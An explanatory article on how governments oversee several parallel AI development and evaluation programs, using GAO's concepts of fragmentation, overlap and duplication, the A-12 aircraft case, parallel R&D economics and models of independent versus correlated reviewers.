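# How Governments Oversee Several Parallel AI Development and Evaluation Programs Within One Structure

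## What does it mean to oversee several programs together?

Overseeing several programs together means looking at them as a group, whereas ordinary supervision looks at each one separately. Governments often pay for or supervise several artificial intelligence (AI) programs with similar aims at the same time. For example, two branches of a military may each build a system to recognize targets, and several offices may test the same commercial model before its release. The US Department of Defense alone had 378 AI use cases in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. A use case is a specific scenario in which people use AI, so the number of separate programs may well differ.

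### Programs, portfolios and compartments

Here, a program is a funded effort to build or test AI systems, with its own manager, budget and goal. Official usage is looser. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), a manual for reviewing related programs, acknowledges that "program" has no standard meaning and applies it to any set of activities with a common purpose that an agency undertakes or proposes in order to carry out its mission.

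The number of programs a reviewer finds depends on how the reviewer defines a program. In a 2012 review, GAO counted 209 federal programs for science and mathematics education in 13 agencies. A year later, an administration committee counted 252 in 11 agencies. The committee left out anything with a dedicated budget under $300,000 but accepted a longer list of purposes. Anyone listing AI programs would have the same problem, because a small AI pilot inside a large logistics contract could be counted as a separate program or treated as a line in another program's budget.

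Parallel programs pursue the same or closely related goals at the same time under separate managers. They become a portfolio only when some body reviews them together so that money, effort or permission can be moved among them. That body is the central reviewer, though it does not always have the authority to move them itself. A compartmented program is harder to bring into a portfolio because even people with a security clearance cannot see its information unless they are on its access list. The US legal form is the special access program, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *special access program* defines as having safeguards beyond those normal for information at the same classification level.

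Development programs build AI systems. For example, the Defense Department set up Maven in 2017 to identify objects in imagery and video for military commands. Evaluation programs test systems, often ones that somebody else built. The best-known American example is run by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, which became CAISSI in autumn 2026). In May 2026, CAISI reported a total of more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released. A reviewer can judge a development program by how well its system performs. An evaluation program is harder to judge because its product is a finding about a model, and checking that finding requires another way of knowing what the model can do.

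GAO uses "program evaluation" to mean a systematic study of how well any program is working and why. The program studied could be an evaluation program. For example, an auditor who examined whether CAISI's tests give reliable answers would be doing a program evaluation.

### Fragmentation, overlap and duplication

Since 2010, US law has required GAO to report every year on federal programs with duplicative goals or activities. The auditors sort their findings into three categories, whose names people outside the field tend to use interchangeably.

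GAO defines fragmentation as cases in which more than one federal agency, or more than one organization within an agency, works in the same broad area of national need "and opportunities exist to improve service delivery." The security of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, fits this definition well. Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026, makes the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security jointly responsible for setting up a testing process for such models, in consultation with several other offices. The arrangement could also be improved. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order leaves it unclear which organizations should do the technical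 work of benchmarking, and with what resources. In 2019 GAO described federal research on two other emerging technologies, quantum computing and synthetic biology, as fragmented and urged the agencies to agree on roles and outcomes.

Agencies or programs overlap when they have similar goals, use similar activities or strategies to reach them, or serve similar beneficiaries. Suppose an army and an air force each train a system to recognize vehicles in drone video, one for artillery crews and the other for pilots. The programs overlap because their activities are much the same, even though their users differ.

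Duplication is a stricter category, in which two or more agencies or programs engage in the same activities or provide the same services to the same beneficiaries. An example is two offices running identical hacking tests on one model and sending the results to the same officials. In June 2026, some members of the Trump administration thought the new order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. "Overlap" is probably a safer word than "duplication" for that case, because the order calls for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities alone, while CAISI also worked on biological risks and, until that month, issued public reports.

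GAO treats none of the three as waste in itself. It says its definitions describe how programs relate to one another, not why they do or whether the results are good or bad. An analyst has to ask whether somebody planned the overlap, for instance to fill a gap or try a new method, and whether the reason still holds. GAO's study of consumer product safety, a field that eight agencies share, found both good and bad effects. The highway safety agency and the consumer product commission both regulate certain infant carriers that also work in cars, and agencies reported that involving several of them added expertise. But it was unclear whether the commission or the Coast Guard should regulate some recreational boating equipment, so both might miss unsafe products.

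These terms are only partly neutral. The definition of fragmentation assumes there is room for improvement, and GAO has described fragmentation and overlap as possible early signs of duplication. A reviewer who starts with these terms will probably notice programs that could be merged sooner than reasons to keep them separate.

### GAO's four steps

In the 2015 guide's review method, the analyst first identifies the programs by picking an organizing principle, such as goals, beneficiaries or budget lines, and listing the programs that fall under it. The analyst then gathers the history, funding and purpose of each program before deciding whether the programs are fragmented, overlapping or duplicative and tracing which of them rely on one another.

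The analyst next lists possible effects, good and bad, on how the programs run, what they achieve and what they cost. If nearly all the effects look good, the analyst may stop looking for corrective action and look only for cheaper ways of doing the same work. If some look bad or uncertain, the third step is to test them against evidence. The analyst collects existing evaluations, checks whether they are relevant and sound, commissions new ones where they are not, and compares the programs' performance and cost-effectiveness. Finally, the analyst gives policymakers options, which may include merging programs, eliminating them or coordinating them better. At each stage before the last, the analyst checks the findings with the agencies concerned.

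This method relies on two assumptions that may not hold for AI. The first is that the analyst can get the list of programs. GAO acknowledges that a program administrator may have no access to information on other agencies' programs, and suggests that such an administrator review only their own agency's programs. Among secret AI programs, these limited reviews could become the norm. The second assumption is that someone has measured the programs' results, or can. When GAO studied federal food aid in 2010, it found that little was known about the effectiveness of 11 of the 18 programs, even though food aid has a decades-long history and almost no secrecy.

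### To see, to compare, to decide

The word "oversight" lumps together three powers. The first is seeing the programs, which means knowing that they exist and being able to read their results. The second is comparing them, which requires judging them on one scale. The third is making decisions about them, such as whether to fund, merge or stop them, or hold back the release of what they make.

Suppose a country's defense ministry, energy ministry and intelligence service each pay a team to build an AI system that finds flaws in power-grid software. The defense team reports that its system finds 90 percent of the flaws that the team itself planted in test software. The energy team reports that its system finds 60 percent of flaws that had caused real breakdowns. The intelligence service reports nothing because only approved people can access its program. The cabinet office that collects these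 reports sees results from only two of the three programs, and it cannot tell which of those two systems is better, because the planted flaws may have been easier to find.

Suppose the cabinet office now requires both teams to take a common test, with the same tasks, conditions and scoring rules. Out of the same 100 flaws, the defense system finds 55 and the energy system finds 70. The office can now compare the two systems, but the ministries control the money, and the defense ministry carries on as before. The finance ministry can cut any budget line, but its staff have not read the test results. They cut the energy program because it costs more, and the country loses the better of the two systems. Nobody in the cabinet office or the finance ministry knows that the intelligence service's system would have found 85. Giving the cabinet office control of the budgets would prevent that cut,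 but the third program would still be left out of the comparison.

Governments struggle to keep track of their own programs even when secrecy is not the obstacle. Congress has required the White House budget office to build an inventory of all federal programs since 2011. GAO's *Federal Programs* (2026) examined the January 2025 version, which lists 2,623 programs, and found that it omits all defense programs and falls short on 13 of 20 legal requirements. Programs can also be hard to find in an inventory. In an earlier attempt in 2013, 24 agencies each defined "program" in their own way, and when GAO searched the results for 158 known science and mathematics education programs, it found only 51. According to GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), without a complete and useful inventory it is hard to determine how many programs support a given goal, which agencies run them, or what each one costs.

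GAO can evidently influence programs through its advice, though it has no power to merge or close them. Its auditors can see much of what agencies do and compare some of it. Between 2011 and March 2026, they made 2,003 recommendations to agencies on duplication and cost savings, and raised another 145 matters for Congress to consider. Agencies had carried out 74 percent of theirs and Congress 43 percent. After one GAO review, the Missile Defense Agency and the Space Development Agency, which risked developing similar satellites, agreed in August 2022 that the first would set requirements and the second would build the satellites. GAO estimates that this will save about $3.8 billion over seven years. Still, the agencies chose to sign the agreement, and GAO could not have forced them to.

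### Whose programs are they?

How much of each power a central reviewer can get depends on who owns the programs. A government starts from the strongest position with programs it funds, because it can demand results as a condition of funding and withdraw the money. It may still divide those powers among several bodies. GAO reports that the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues central guidance on responsible AI, while the military services and defense agencies carry it out.

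The government does not set private developers' budgets, and their models are valuable trade secrets, so officials have to gain access through law, contract or consent. Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It also says that section may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. This gives the government limited power to examine models, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

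As in the invented country, one body can compare the programs while another makes the decisions. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, according to Transformer's July 2026 commentary *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. That summer, the administration used export controls to block two models from the AI company Anthropic. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier but to have had little influence on the outcome.

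A government may also have to oversee several testing offices of its own. Funding them gives it some control, but it also needs to compare their tests. Two offices can give the same model different scores because one removed the model's safeguards, allowed it more time, or set harder tasks. A reviewer then has to work out whether one office is wrong or both are right about different things. The offices' independence is also a concern. Officials recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Critics fear that this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others expect it to bring the center prominence and money. The White House has also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal agencies on AI, but its role appears to be advisory, since its reported task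 in the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* is to develop recommendations and submit a report within 120 days.

An office can both oversee and be overseen, as CAISSI is when it examines private developers' models while the White House supervises its work. One response to this overlap is to put a single body over every program, with access to all of them, one scale for judging them and the authority to act. It is unclear whether one body could do all this, and the arrangement would have drawbacks. Programs would spend time reporting to it, an attacker could find sensitive details of many models in one place, and a mistake in its common test would affect the assessment of every program.

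## What went wrong when programs were reviewed separately?

Much of the argument for having one body oversee many programs comes from the American military of the 1980s and early 1990s. The Defense Department was then moving more of its work into secret programs whose managers decided who could see them. Investigators later blamed this arrangement for wasted money and for part of the failure of the Navy's A-12 attack aircraft. Some of that blame is better supported than the rest, and auditors have since found similar problems in programs that were not secret.

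### One technology under three sets of rules

In June 1993, the secretary of defense and the director of central intelligence convened the Joint Security Commission to make security in their agencies simpler and cheaper. Its report, *Redefining Security* (1994), is mainly about clearances, guards and classification levels. It discusses duplicated research only where secrecy seemed to be the cause.

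In the chapter *Classification Management*, the commission counted over one hundred special access programs in the Defense Department, many of them split into further compartments. Each program's manager could set its security rules. Some programs were "unacknowledged", meaning the government would not admit they existed. The commission thought this status greatly raised a program's cost and could hide it from people in other agencies working on the same technology. The government might then pay for the same invention several times.

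In the commission's main example, two military services and the Energy Department all had programs using the same technological application. One service classified its program as Top Secret with special access and required that it be protected with deadly force. The other chose Secret with special access, which in practice meant little more than strict need-to-know controls. The Energy Department treated its program as ordinary Secret information, which cleared staff could share with one another at their own discretion. A spy would presumably have started with the Energy Department, so the first service's deadly force requirement may have added little security.

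This example does not quite illustrate the commission's warning, because the three managers knew about one another's programs and still refused to agree on a common standard of protection. They needed someone above them to impose one. The commission said such refusals were not uncommon, but it did not name the technology or say whether the three agencies had paid to develop the same thing. Its claim that the government "may" pay several times over therefore rests on reasoning about how secrecy works and on what critics of the system told it. The commission also found one or two cases in which programs coordinated on shared technical problems, and it praised the Pentagon's joint review of stealth technologies.

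The commission was firmer about officials who lacked information they needed. Defense officials had decided not to brief the director of central intelligence on certain programs that affected national intelligence. Military commanders could not reliably find out which secret weapons would be available to them, or when. Some managers of secret programs would not accept that open research had caught up with theirs, so they kept outside researchers away from problems those researchers might have helped solve. The commission thought these lost opportunities probably cost far more than the security controls, though it had no figure for either.

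Telephones are the chapter's most concrete example of duplication. Several agencies had paid for "sterile" lines to hide contractors' links with the government, and one contractor ended up with 200 of them, as well as 173 secure telephones of one kind and 145 of another.

### Congress objects, then leaves it to the Pentagon

Congress had complained about special access before the commission met. In 1991, the House Armed Services Committee concluded that the special access system was "now adversely affecting the national security it is intended to support" (quoted in FAS 2013, a Federation of American Scientists commentary on later Pentagon rules). The commentary connects this conclusion with the A-12 and with Timber Wind, a secret program to build a nuclear-powered rocket.

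Congress did not turn this strong verdict into law that year. The House and Senate committees each proposed changes to how the Pentagon managed and disclosed these programs. Negotiators from the two chambers deleted both sets of proposals when they settled the defense bill, noting that the deputy secretary of defense had assured them he would improve matters. FAS's newsletter issue *FOIA Amendments Proposed* called this a surrender. The word is unsurprising because FAS was campaigning against government secrecy, but the sequence of events justifies some of its frustration.

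The same newsletter raised the more basic problem that nobody knew how many special access programs there were. The definition was vague, and officials often ignored it. In 1985, GAO had told a Senate committee that about 5,000 or 6,000 special access contracts were active. That number is hard to compare with the commission's later count of over one hundred programs, because one program can involve many contracts.

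According to GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1989), the Defense Department had increased the number of audit and inspection agencies monitoring its secret programs from two to eight since 1978. But some reviewers had trouble getting timely access, and the Air Force and Navy had not sent the responsible Pentagon official the required annual reports on security and audits. Although eight agencies were reviewing parts of the programs, that official could not oversee them across the services as intended.

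### The A-12

In 1984, the deputy secretary of defense told the Navy to develop a stealthy attack aircraft that could fly from carriers. It was a special access program from the start. In January 1988, the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the aircraft. The contract had a ceiling price of about $4.8 billion, and the companies would have to pay any costs above that. The aircraft was due to fly in June 1990.

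A central reviewer examined the A-12 alongside other aircraft programs and passed it, although the A-12 is usually described as a program that escaped review. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the Major Aircraft Review in December 1989, and it covered the A-12, a fighter, a bomber and a transport plane. In April 1990, he announced that the A-12 would continue, with 620 aircraft for the Navy instead of 858, and that it would fly early the next year. On May 31, the Navy ordered the first six production aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day, the contractors told the Navy that they would miss the schedule, fail to meet some specifications and exceed the contract's ceiling price by more than they could absorb.

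The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) traces how an earlier review missed the program's cost and schedule problems. In July 1989, a Navy cost analyst noted that the contract might exceed its ceiling by about $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon comptroller's staff projected an overrun of $500 million and a year's delay. They withdrew their draft after the Navy secretary and the Pentagon's acquisition chief, John Betti, disagreed with it. In January 1990, the earlier review's working group accepted strong assurances from the program manager and postponed a closer look at costs.

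On March 26, with the review nearly over, Betti's deputy asked a cost analyst named Gaylord Christle to check several special access programs. Until then, nobody had given Christle the A-12's cost reports, although the Navy sent them every quarter to the secretary's office, where staff kept them under special access rules. Christle compared the figures with those of earlier aircraft at the same point in their development. Within a day or two, he reported that the contract would run at least $1 billion over its ceiling and at least a year late. (The Pentagon's research director later objected that the analysis had not covered the schedule at all.)

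Christle's concern came up at two briefings for Cheney, on March 28 and April 5, but only as one program risk among others. Betti told investigators that he had regarded Christle as a "new kid on the block" whose data were open to interpretation. Betti accepted the contractors' assurances instead, and his April 17 memorandum to Cheney omitted his own staff's estimate.

Cheney refused to bail the companies out, and the Navy terminated the contract on January 7, 1991, before the aircraft had ever flown. By then, the contractors had spent $3.88 billion and the government had paid them $2.68 billion, according to *General Dynamics Corporation v. United States* (Spiers, 2013), a law journal note on the long court case that followed. These sums don't measure what better oversight would have saved, since the technical problems were real and an earlier cancellation would still have left a large bill.

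### How much of this was secrecy?

The official inquiry, by senior Navy lawyer Chester Paul Beach, found in November 1990 that the existing controls could have revealed the A-12's problems if officials had operated them properly. Beach blamed the program manager for playing down bad data and the head of the Naval Air Systems Command for not supervising the contract adequately. The Department of Defense Inspector General judged his account of events accurate and adopted his recommendations in full, but did not examine the internal controls itself. The finding that the controls were sufficient therefore comes from the Navy's inquiry into its own program.

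The journalist David Montgomery gave secrecy a larger role in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991), but still listed it as one of four causes, along with protective Navy officials, a timid bureaucracy and overoptimistic contractors. Secrecy kept staff of the defense and Navy secretaries away from the program, and people passed on by word of mouth what they would normally have written down. The inspector general also found that after a visit to the General Dynamics plant in January 1990, government cost analysts had to hand their notes to the contractor for a security review. One set went missing, and the contractor then concluded that the lost notes had contained nothing classified.

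Some of the failures can be explained without secrecy. In May 1990, the contractors privately admitted to the program manager that they would very likely exceed the ceiling. His superior, an admiral, did not want to bring the Navy's acquisition head a problem without a solution because he feared being given one he might not like. The manager cut his warning to two pages, then to one, and finally said nothing at the meeting. A Los Angeles Times (1990) editorial charged that subordinates had deliberately deceived Cheney. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone on the secretary's own staff had intentionally suppressed Christle's figures. The staff had either failed to recognize what the figures meant or dismissed them as wrong.

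Secrecy probably delayed an independent check for many months, and Christle's speed suggests that an earlier check would have been useful. But three sets of analysts predicted an overrun before the contractors admitted it, and senior officials discounted all three. Opening the files earlier would have helped only if Betti or someone else with authority had believed what was in them.

The A-12 may also have suffered because programs could not learn from one another. A Pentagon analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine said the two contractors, who were on rival teams for a new Air Force fighter, would not share technologies that could have helped. The contractors later argued in court that the government had withheld knowledge they needed to do the work. Testing that claim required information from two other secret stealth programs, the B-2 bomber and the F-117A. The government invoked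 the state secrets privilege, and a lower court decided that a trial without the hidden facts would be a "sham". Spiers recounts that the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that courts should leave the parties in such a dispute as they found them. No court has established whether the contractors were right, but if they were, the Navy paid them to rediscover things the Air Force already knew, which is what the commission feared.

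The A-12 is only one aircraft, so its cancellation cannot show whether secret programs do worse in general. GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992) offers better evidence because it compared many programs. It concluded that cost increases, delays and performance problems were similar in special access programs and ordinary ones. It also found that the Defense Department monitored the secret programs less well, with weaker internal controls and record-keeping. The similar results are evidence against secrecy being the main cause of failures like the A-12's. They are not conclusive, because the full report is classified and outsiders cannot check how alike the two groups of programs were. They also don't show whether secret programs duplicated each other's work, since two programs could build the same device and both finish on time and within budget.

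### The same trouble in the open

GAO found plenty of overlap in the Pentagon's efforts against roadside bombs, which killed many American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Pentagon had created a lead office for this work in 2006, but in 2012 GAO reported that the office had no complete list of the projects. The auditors surveyed military organizations to build their own list and identified 1,340 possible projects funded since fiscal year 2008. Nineteen organizations were working on 107 projects to counter bombs set off by cell phone.

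Running a hundred projects on one problem during a war may have been reasonable, especially when the enemy kept changing its methods. GAO treated the number as a sign of overlap and possible duplication, but did not claim that 106 of the projects were unnecessary. It criticized the lead office for being unable to tell which projects were unnecessary. Without a list, the office could not compare the projects or notice when two teams were repeating the same work.

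GAO made a milder criticism in 2019, when it called for agencies to agree on roles and outcomes in quantum computing and synthetic biology. Such an agreement helps reviewers compare programs. If one agency funds quantum research for code-breaking and another for chemistry, a reviewer cannot say which is doing better until someone decides what the government wants from the two together. But the lack of an agreement does not prove that two agencies funded the same research.

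The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, examined AI investment in a 2024 report. The European Commission and the member states had been trying to coordinate their AI plans since 2018, but the auditors found that this had not worked well because the Commission lacked the information and governance tools it needed. It was unclear how much each country would contribute to the EU's overall investment targets, and the Commission had no proper system for monitoring how its AI investments performed. The Commission was in a weaker position than the Pentagon because a defense secretary can order the military services to provide their figures, while national governments decide their own AI budgets and can leave the Commission uninformed.

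### Four kinds of failure

These cases involve four different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

The counter-bomb office had no complete list of programs. Neither did anyone who tried to count special access programs in the 1980s, nor the intelligence director whom defense officials had not briefed. A survey can fix this in an open field, as GAO's did, but when a program's existence is secret, someone with authority over the secrets has to provide the list.

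Before March 1990, Christle could know that the A-12 existed, but he could not read its cost reports. Auditors waiting to get into special access programs in the 1980s were in much the same position. Adding more reviewers does little good if each of them has to wait for the same access.

Without a *common measure*, a reviewer can read every file and still be unable to rank the programs. The agencies in quantum computing had not agreed on outcomes, and the European Commission could not track the performance of its investments. Christle, by contrast, could compare the A-12's costs with those of earlier aircraft, which is a large part of why he needed only a day or two. He could tell that the program was in trouble compared with its predecessors, but not whether the Navy should have been building a different aircraft.

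Finally, a reviewer may have *no authority to act*. The managers in the commission's example could refuse a common standard because nobody required them to accept one. Christle could brief his superiors but could not stop the Navy from ordering six more aircraft. Betti's case is harder to explain this way, because he had a great deal of authority and used it to let the program proceed. Giving a central body more power would not by itself have corrected that mistake, and might have made it harder for others to challenge.

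### What the critics left unproved

Almost none of these critics measured how much joint review or merging programs would have saved. The Joint Security Commission wrote that judging the cost of changes to security policy was "practically impossible" because the government's accounting systems did not collect security costs, and it recommended a new system that would. Its claim that secrecy made the government pay repeatedly was therefore plausible but unmeasured.

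The critics also had reason to look at failures. The inspector general examined the A-12 because it had gone badly wrong, and the House committee issued its judgment a few months after the Navy ended the contract. Nobody seems to have studied a group of parallel programs, including successful ones, to see how often two of them had solved the same problem without knowing it. GAO's comparison of secret and ordinary programs comes closest, but it did not find the difference in results that the critics would have predicted.

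GAO expects two American agencies to avoid $3.8 billion in costs through their agreement on missile-tracking satellites. This is a rare estimate of the financial value of cooperation, but it is a forecast, and nobody can observe what the agencies would have spent without the agreement.

Such estimates are hard to make well. Suppose two agencies each plan to spend $100 million on a device that jams the signal to a roadside bomb. Canceling one program appears to save $100 million. But the surviving device now has to work in both agencies' vehicles, which adds $30 million, and ending the other contract early costs $20 million, so the saving falls to $50 million. That figure is right only if the surviving device works, and it leaves out the value of having a second one if it does not.

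## When is duplication worth paying for?

A government that cancels one of two similar programs saves money but gives up the chance to learn which was better. The economist Richard Nelson examined this tradeoff while studying Air Force research at RAND, a nonprofit research institute. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he argued that the most efficient way to develop a weapon may be to run several projects through the early, cheaper stages. He published a fuller version of the argument in 1961.

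### Paying to find out

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, describes Nelson's example of a new fighter aircraft. The Air Force can build and fly a prototype in 20 months for $10 million. Each design has a 40 percent chance of turning out well. If it does, finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months; otherwise, it takes $100 million and 50 months.

With one prototype, the Air Force can expect to spend $90 million and wait 58 months. With two, it finishes the better design and drops the other, which lowers the expected cost to $88 million and the expected wait to 50.8 months. The second prototype costs $10 million but cuts the expected cost of the later stage by $12 million. A third would cut only another $7.2 million, so it would raise the total expected cost. It would also save about four more months, so three prototypes are best if the Air Force would pay $1 million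 for each month saved.

These savings depend on dropping the weaker design. If the Air Force completed both, it would expect to spend $180 million, twice the cost of a single program. In the example, it should drop one right after the prototype flies, because that test clearly shows which designs are good. Real test results are often less clear. Abernathy and Rosenbloom's *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (1969) describes keeping approaches going until a clear choice is possible. By Nelson's logic, the weaker program should get more funding only if the next test could change the choice and would save more, on average, than it costs.

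Nelson left out the cheaper plan of building one prototype and starting another only if the first disappoints. Scherer calculates that with up to three tries, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, but the wait grows to 65.7 months. On these figures, building two prototypes at once is better if a month's delay costs more than about half a million dollars. Parallel programs are therefore largely a way of saving time, as in the Manhattan Project, which simultaneously pursued several methods of making bomb material. A government in no hurry should probably try one approach after another.

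An AI agency could copy Nelson's plan by paying several teams to build small systems and then funding one large training run. This would work badly if the small systems' results were a poor guide to how the large system would perform.

A second program also gives officials something to compare the first with. The US Commission on Government Procurement (1972) complained that when only one effort is under way, officials have no standard for judging its efficiency. They then have to pay for its delays and impose costly controls on it. On the A-12, for example, Christle had to judge costs against those of older aircraft.

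### Three programs and one assumption

Suppose a government funds three teams to build an AI system that finds flaws in power-grid software, and each has a 30 percent chance of success. If the teams' outcomes are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3 percent, so the government has a 65.7 percent chance of getting at least one working system.

But suppose all three teams train their systems on planted flaws, assuming that these resemble real ones. The assumption has a 50 percent chance of being right. If it is right, each team has a 60 percent chance of success, and if it is wrong, they all fail. Each team's own chance is still 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent, but the chance of at least one success is only 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or 46.8 percent.

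Two independent programs would have had a better chance, 51 percent, for two-thirds of the money. Adding more teams that make the same assumption would help little, because even a hundred of them could not raise the chance above 50 percent.

Engineers call this a common-mode failure. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives the example of the European rocket Ariane 5, which broke up 39 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its guidance computer had shut down after producing a number too large for it to handle. The backup computer was identical, so it did the same a few milliseconds later.

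The usual remedy is to have different teams design the parts differently. Downer reports that this is safer than using identical backups but less safe than full independence would be. Designers with similar training who receive the same specification tend to produce similar designs. AI teams may well have this problem, especially if they build on the same commercial model.

Some parallel programs barely differ. In the 1950s, the Air Force developed the Thor missile and the Army developed Jupiter, which one general called "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet." Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the Various Meanings of Redundancy*, treat the pair as waste caused by the services' desire to expand. Two similar missiles could still protect the government if one contractor did poor work, but they would be little help against a mistake common to both designs.

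Secrecy between programs can help keep them different. The Commission on Government Procurement criticized technical leveling, in which the best features of each proposal spread to the others until the proposals were much alike. Secrecy would make that harder, but it also prevents useful learning, and Scherer found that the case for parallel projects is stronger when the projects can learn from one another. It may be best for teams to share facts, such as which tests their systems failed, while keeping their designs to themselves.

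### Two reviewers

A second reviewer can change which mistakes the government makes, but cannot give it a better model. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how an organization's structure affects two kinds of error, rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones. In a hierarchy, as they define it, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, several people can each approve projects on their own, so a project one person rejects can still go ahead if another accepts it.

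Suppose two reviewers each pass 90 percent of safe AI models and 20 percent of unsafe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, a safe model passes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2 × 0.2. If either may approve, a model fails only when both reject it.

| Rule | Safe models passed | Unsafe models passed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% |
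| Both of two must approve | 81% | 4% |
| Either of two may approve | 99% | 36% |
| Two of three must approve | 97.2% | 10.4% |

The choice between the two-reviewer rules depends on how common unsafe models are and how much harm they do. Suppose 1,000 models come up for review and 100 are unsafe. Requiring both reviewers to approve a model stops 16 more unsafe models than using a single reviewer, but it also blocks 81 more safe ones. Leaving aside the second reviewer's salary, this is worthwhile if releasing an unsafe model is more than about five times as bad as blocking a safe one. If only 10 of the 1,000 models were unsafe, releasing one would have to be more than 50 times as bad.

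The arrangement in the last row of the table does better than a single reviewer in both columns, but it means paying for three reviews. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) weighs the gains from more evaluation against its cost, and works out how large a committee should be and how many of its members should have to agree.

### Reviewers with the same blind spot

The 4 percent in the table is correct only if the two offices make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that one unsafe model in ten has a danger that neither office's tests cover, so both offices always pass it, and that each office independently passes one in nine of the other unsafe models. Each office still passes 20 percent of unsafe models overall, but 11.1 percent now get past both, almost three times the figure in the table. Adding more offices with the same gap would not bring that below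 10 percent.

Separate offices can share a weakness if they hire the same people. Downer describes an airliner on which several engines failed because the same maintenance staff had left the same seals out of all three. Two review offices that hired the same contractor to write their tests would run a similar risk.

They would also run it if they used language models to grade the results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but was often outvoted. Part of the shortfall may come from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones.

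The pattern extends beyond legal questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors move together perfectly. It puts the usual figure for human forecasters between 0.1 and 0.3. Choosing better models may make the problem worse, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

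None of these studies tested government reviewers, who can also run experiments and argue with one another. But a government could measure the problem in its own offices. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calculates how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. For verdicts on unsafe models, that figure would be about 11 percent for the independent reviewers above and 38 percent for the pair with the blind spot.

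### Airliners and buses

The political scientist Martin Landau defended overlapping public agencies in a 1969 article in Public Administration Review. He began with a flight that had a problem with its rudder but landed safely because the pilot could use other features of the aircraft. Landau credited the reliability of airliners to such redundancy. He thought it could make government reliable too, and that reformers who cut every overlap might be removing a safety margin.

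The pilot had no spare rudder. In GAO's terms, the aircraft's controls overlapped but did not duplicate one another. This may have helped, since whatever damaged the rudder could also have damaged an identical spare.

Jonathan Bendor tested Landau's idea on public transport. His 1985 book, *Parallel Systems*, grew out of *Redundancy in Public Transit*, a study of three American metropolitan areas. In the San Francisco Bay Area, separate agencies ran overlapping bus and rail services. The bus agency had two long strikes, and the rail agency had mechanical trouble and labor disputes. Because the agencies were almost completely independent, a failure at one did not impair the other, and the two together were more reliable than either alone.

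In Washington, a single agency ran both buses and trains. The system was more reliable than the study had predicted, largely because its technical design was conservative. But the agency's managers seemed to regard finishing the rail system as their real job, and they neglected the old buses for several years. The study found no clear evidence that the merger itself saved money, although cutting bus routes that ran alongside the railway saved several million dollars a year.

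In Minneapolis-St. Paul, two regional agencies promoted rival transit plans. Their dispute gave legislators time to examine the choices, and no participant had imagined the final design. But the dispute also became too personal, and a study of the case recommended formal rules for such contests.

An earthquake tested the Bay Area system again in 1989. Drivers who could not use the Bay Bridge had other bridges, and many commuters switched to the rail tunnel under the bay. Access Magazine's *Redundancy the Lesson from the Loma Prieta Earthquake* notes that the tunnel had a huge amount of unused capacity, which an auditor might reasonably have called waste a year earlier.

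Three cases are few, and they only partly support separation, since the merged system in Washington ran fairly well. Failures can also be harder to notice in AI review than in public transport. Passengers notice at once when a bus fails to arrive and can take the train, but a dangerous capability that a reviewer misses may go unnoticed for months. A second reviewer held in reserve is therefore of little use, and both reviewers need to examine the model before its release.

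### Cost, slack and shopping

The government has to pay for a second office's staff, and developers have to go through another round of forms and meetings. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, by Xiong, Wang and colleagues, found that redundant agencies raised contractors' compliance costs in public-private partnerships in China. Two AI testing offices could avoid some of this burden by accepting the same paperwork while running separate tests.

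Reviewers may also be less careful when they know someone else is checking. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned of this problem among guards at nuclear facilities. He added that guards can fail together, such as when one is secretly helping the attackers, and that people who feel better protected may take more risks. Similarly, an AI developer might test its own model less thoroughly because it expects the government to catch any problems.

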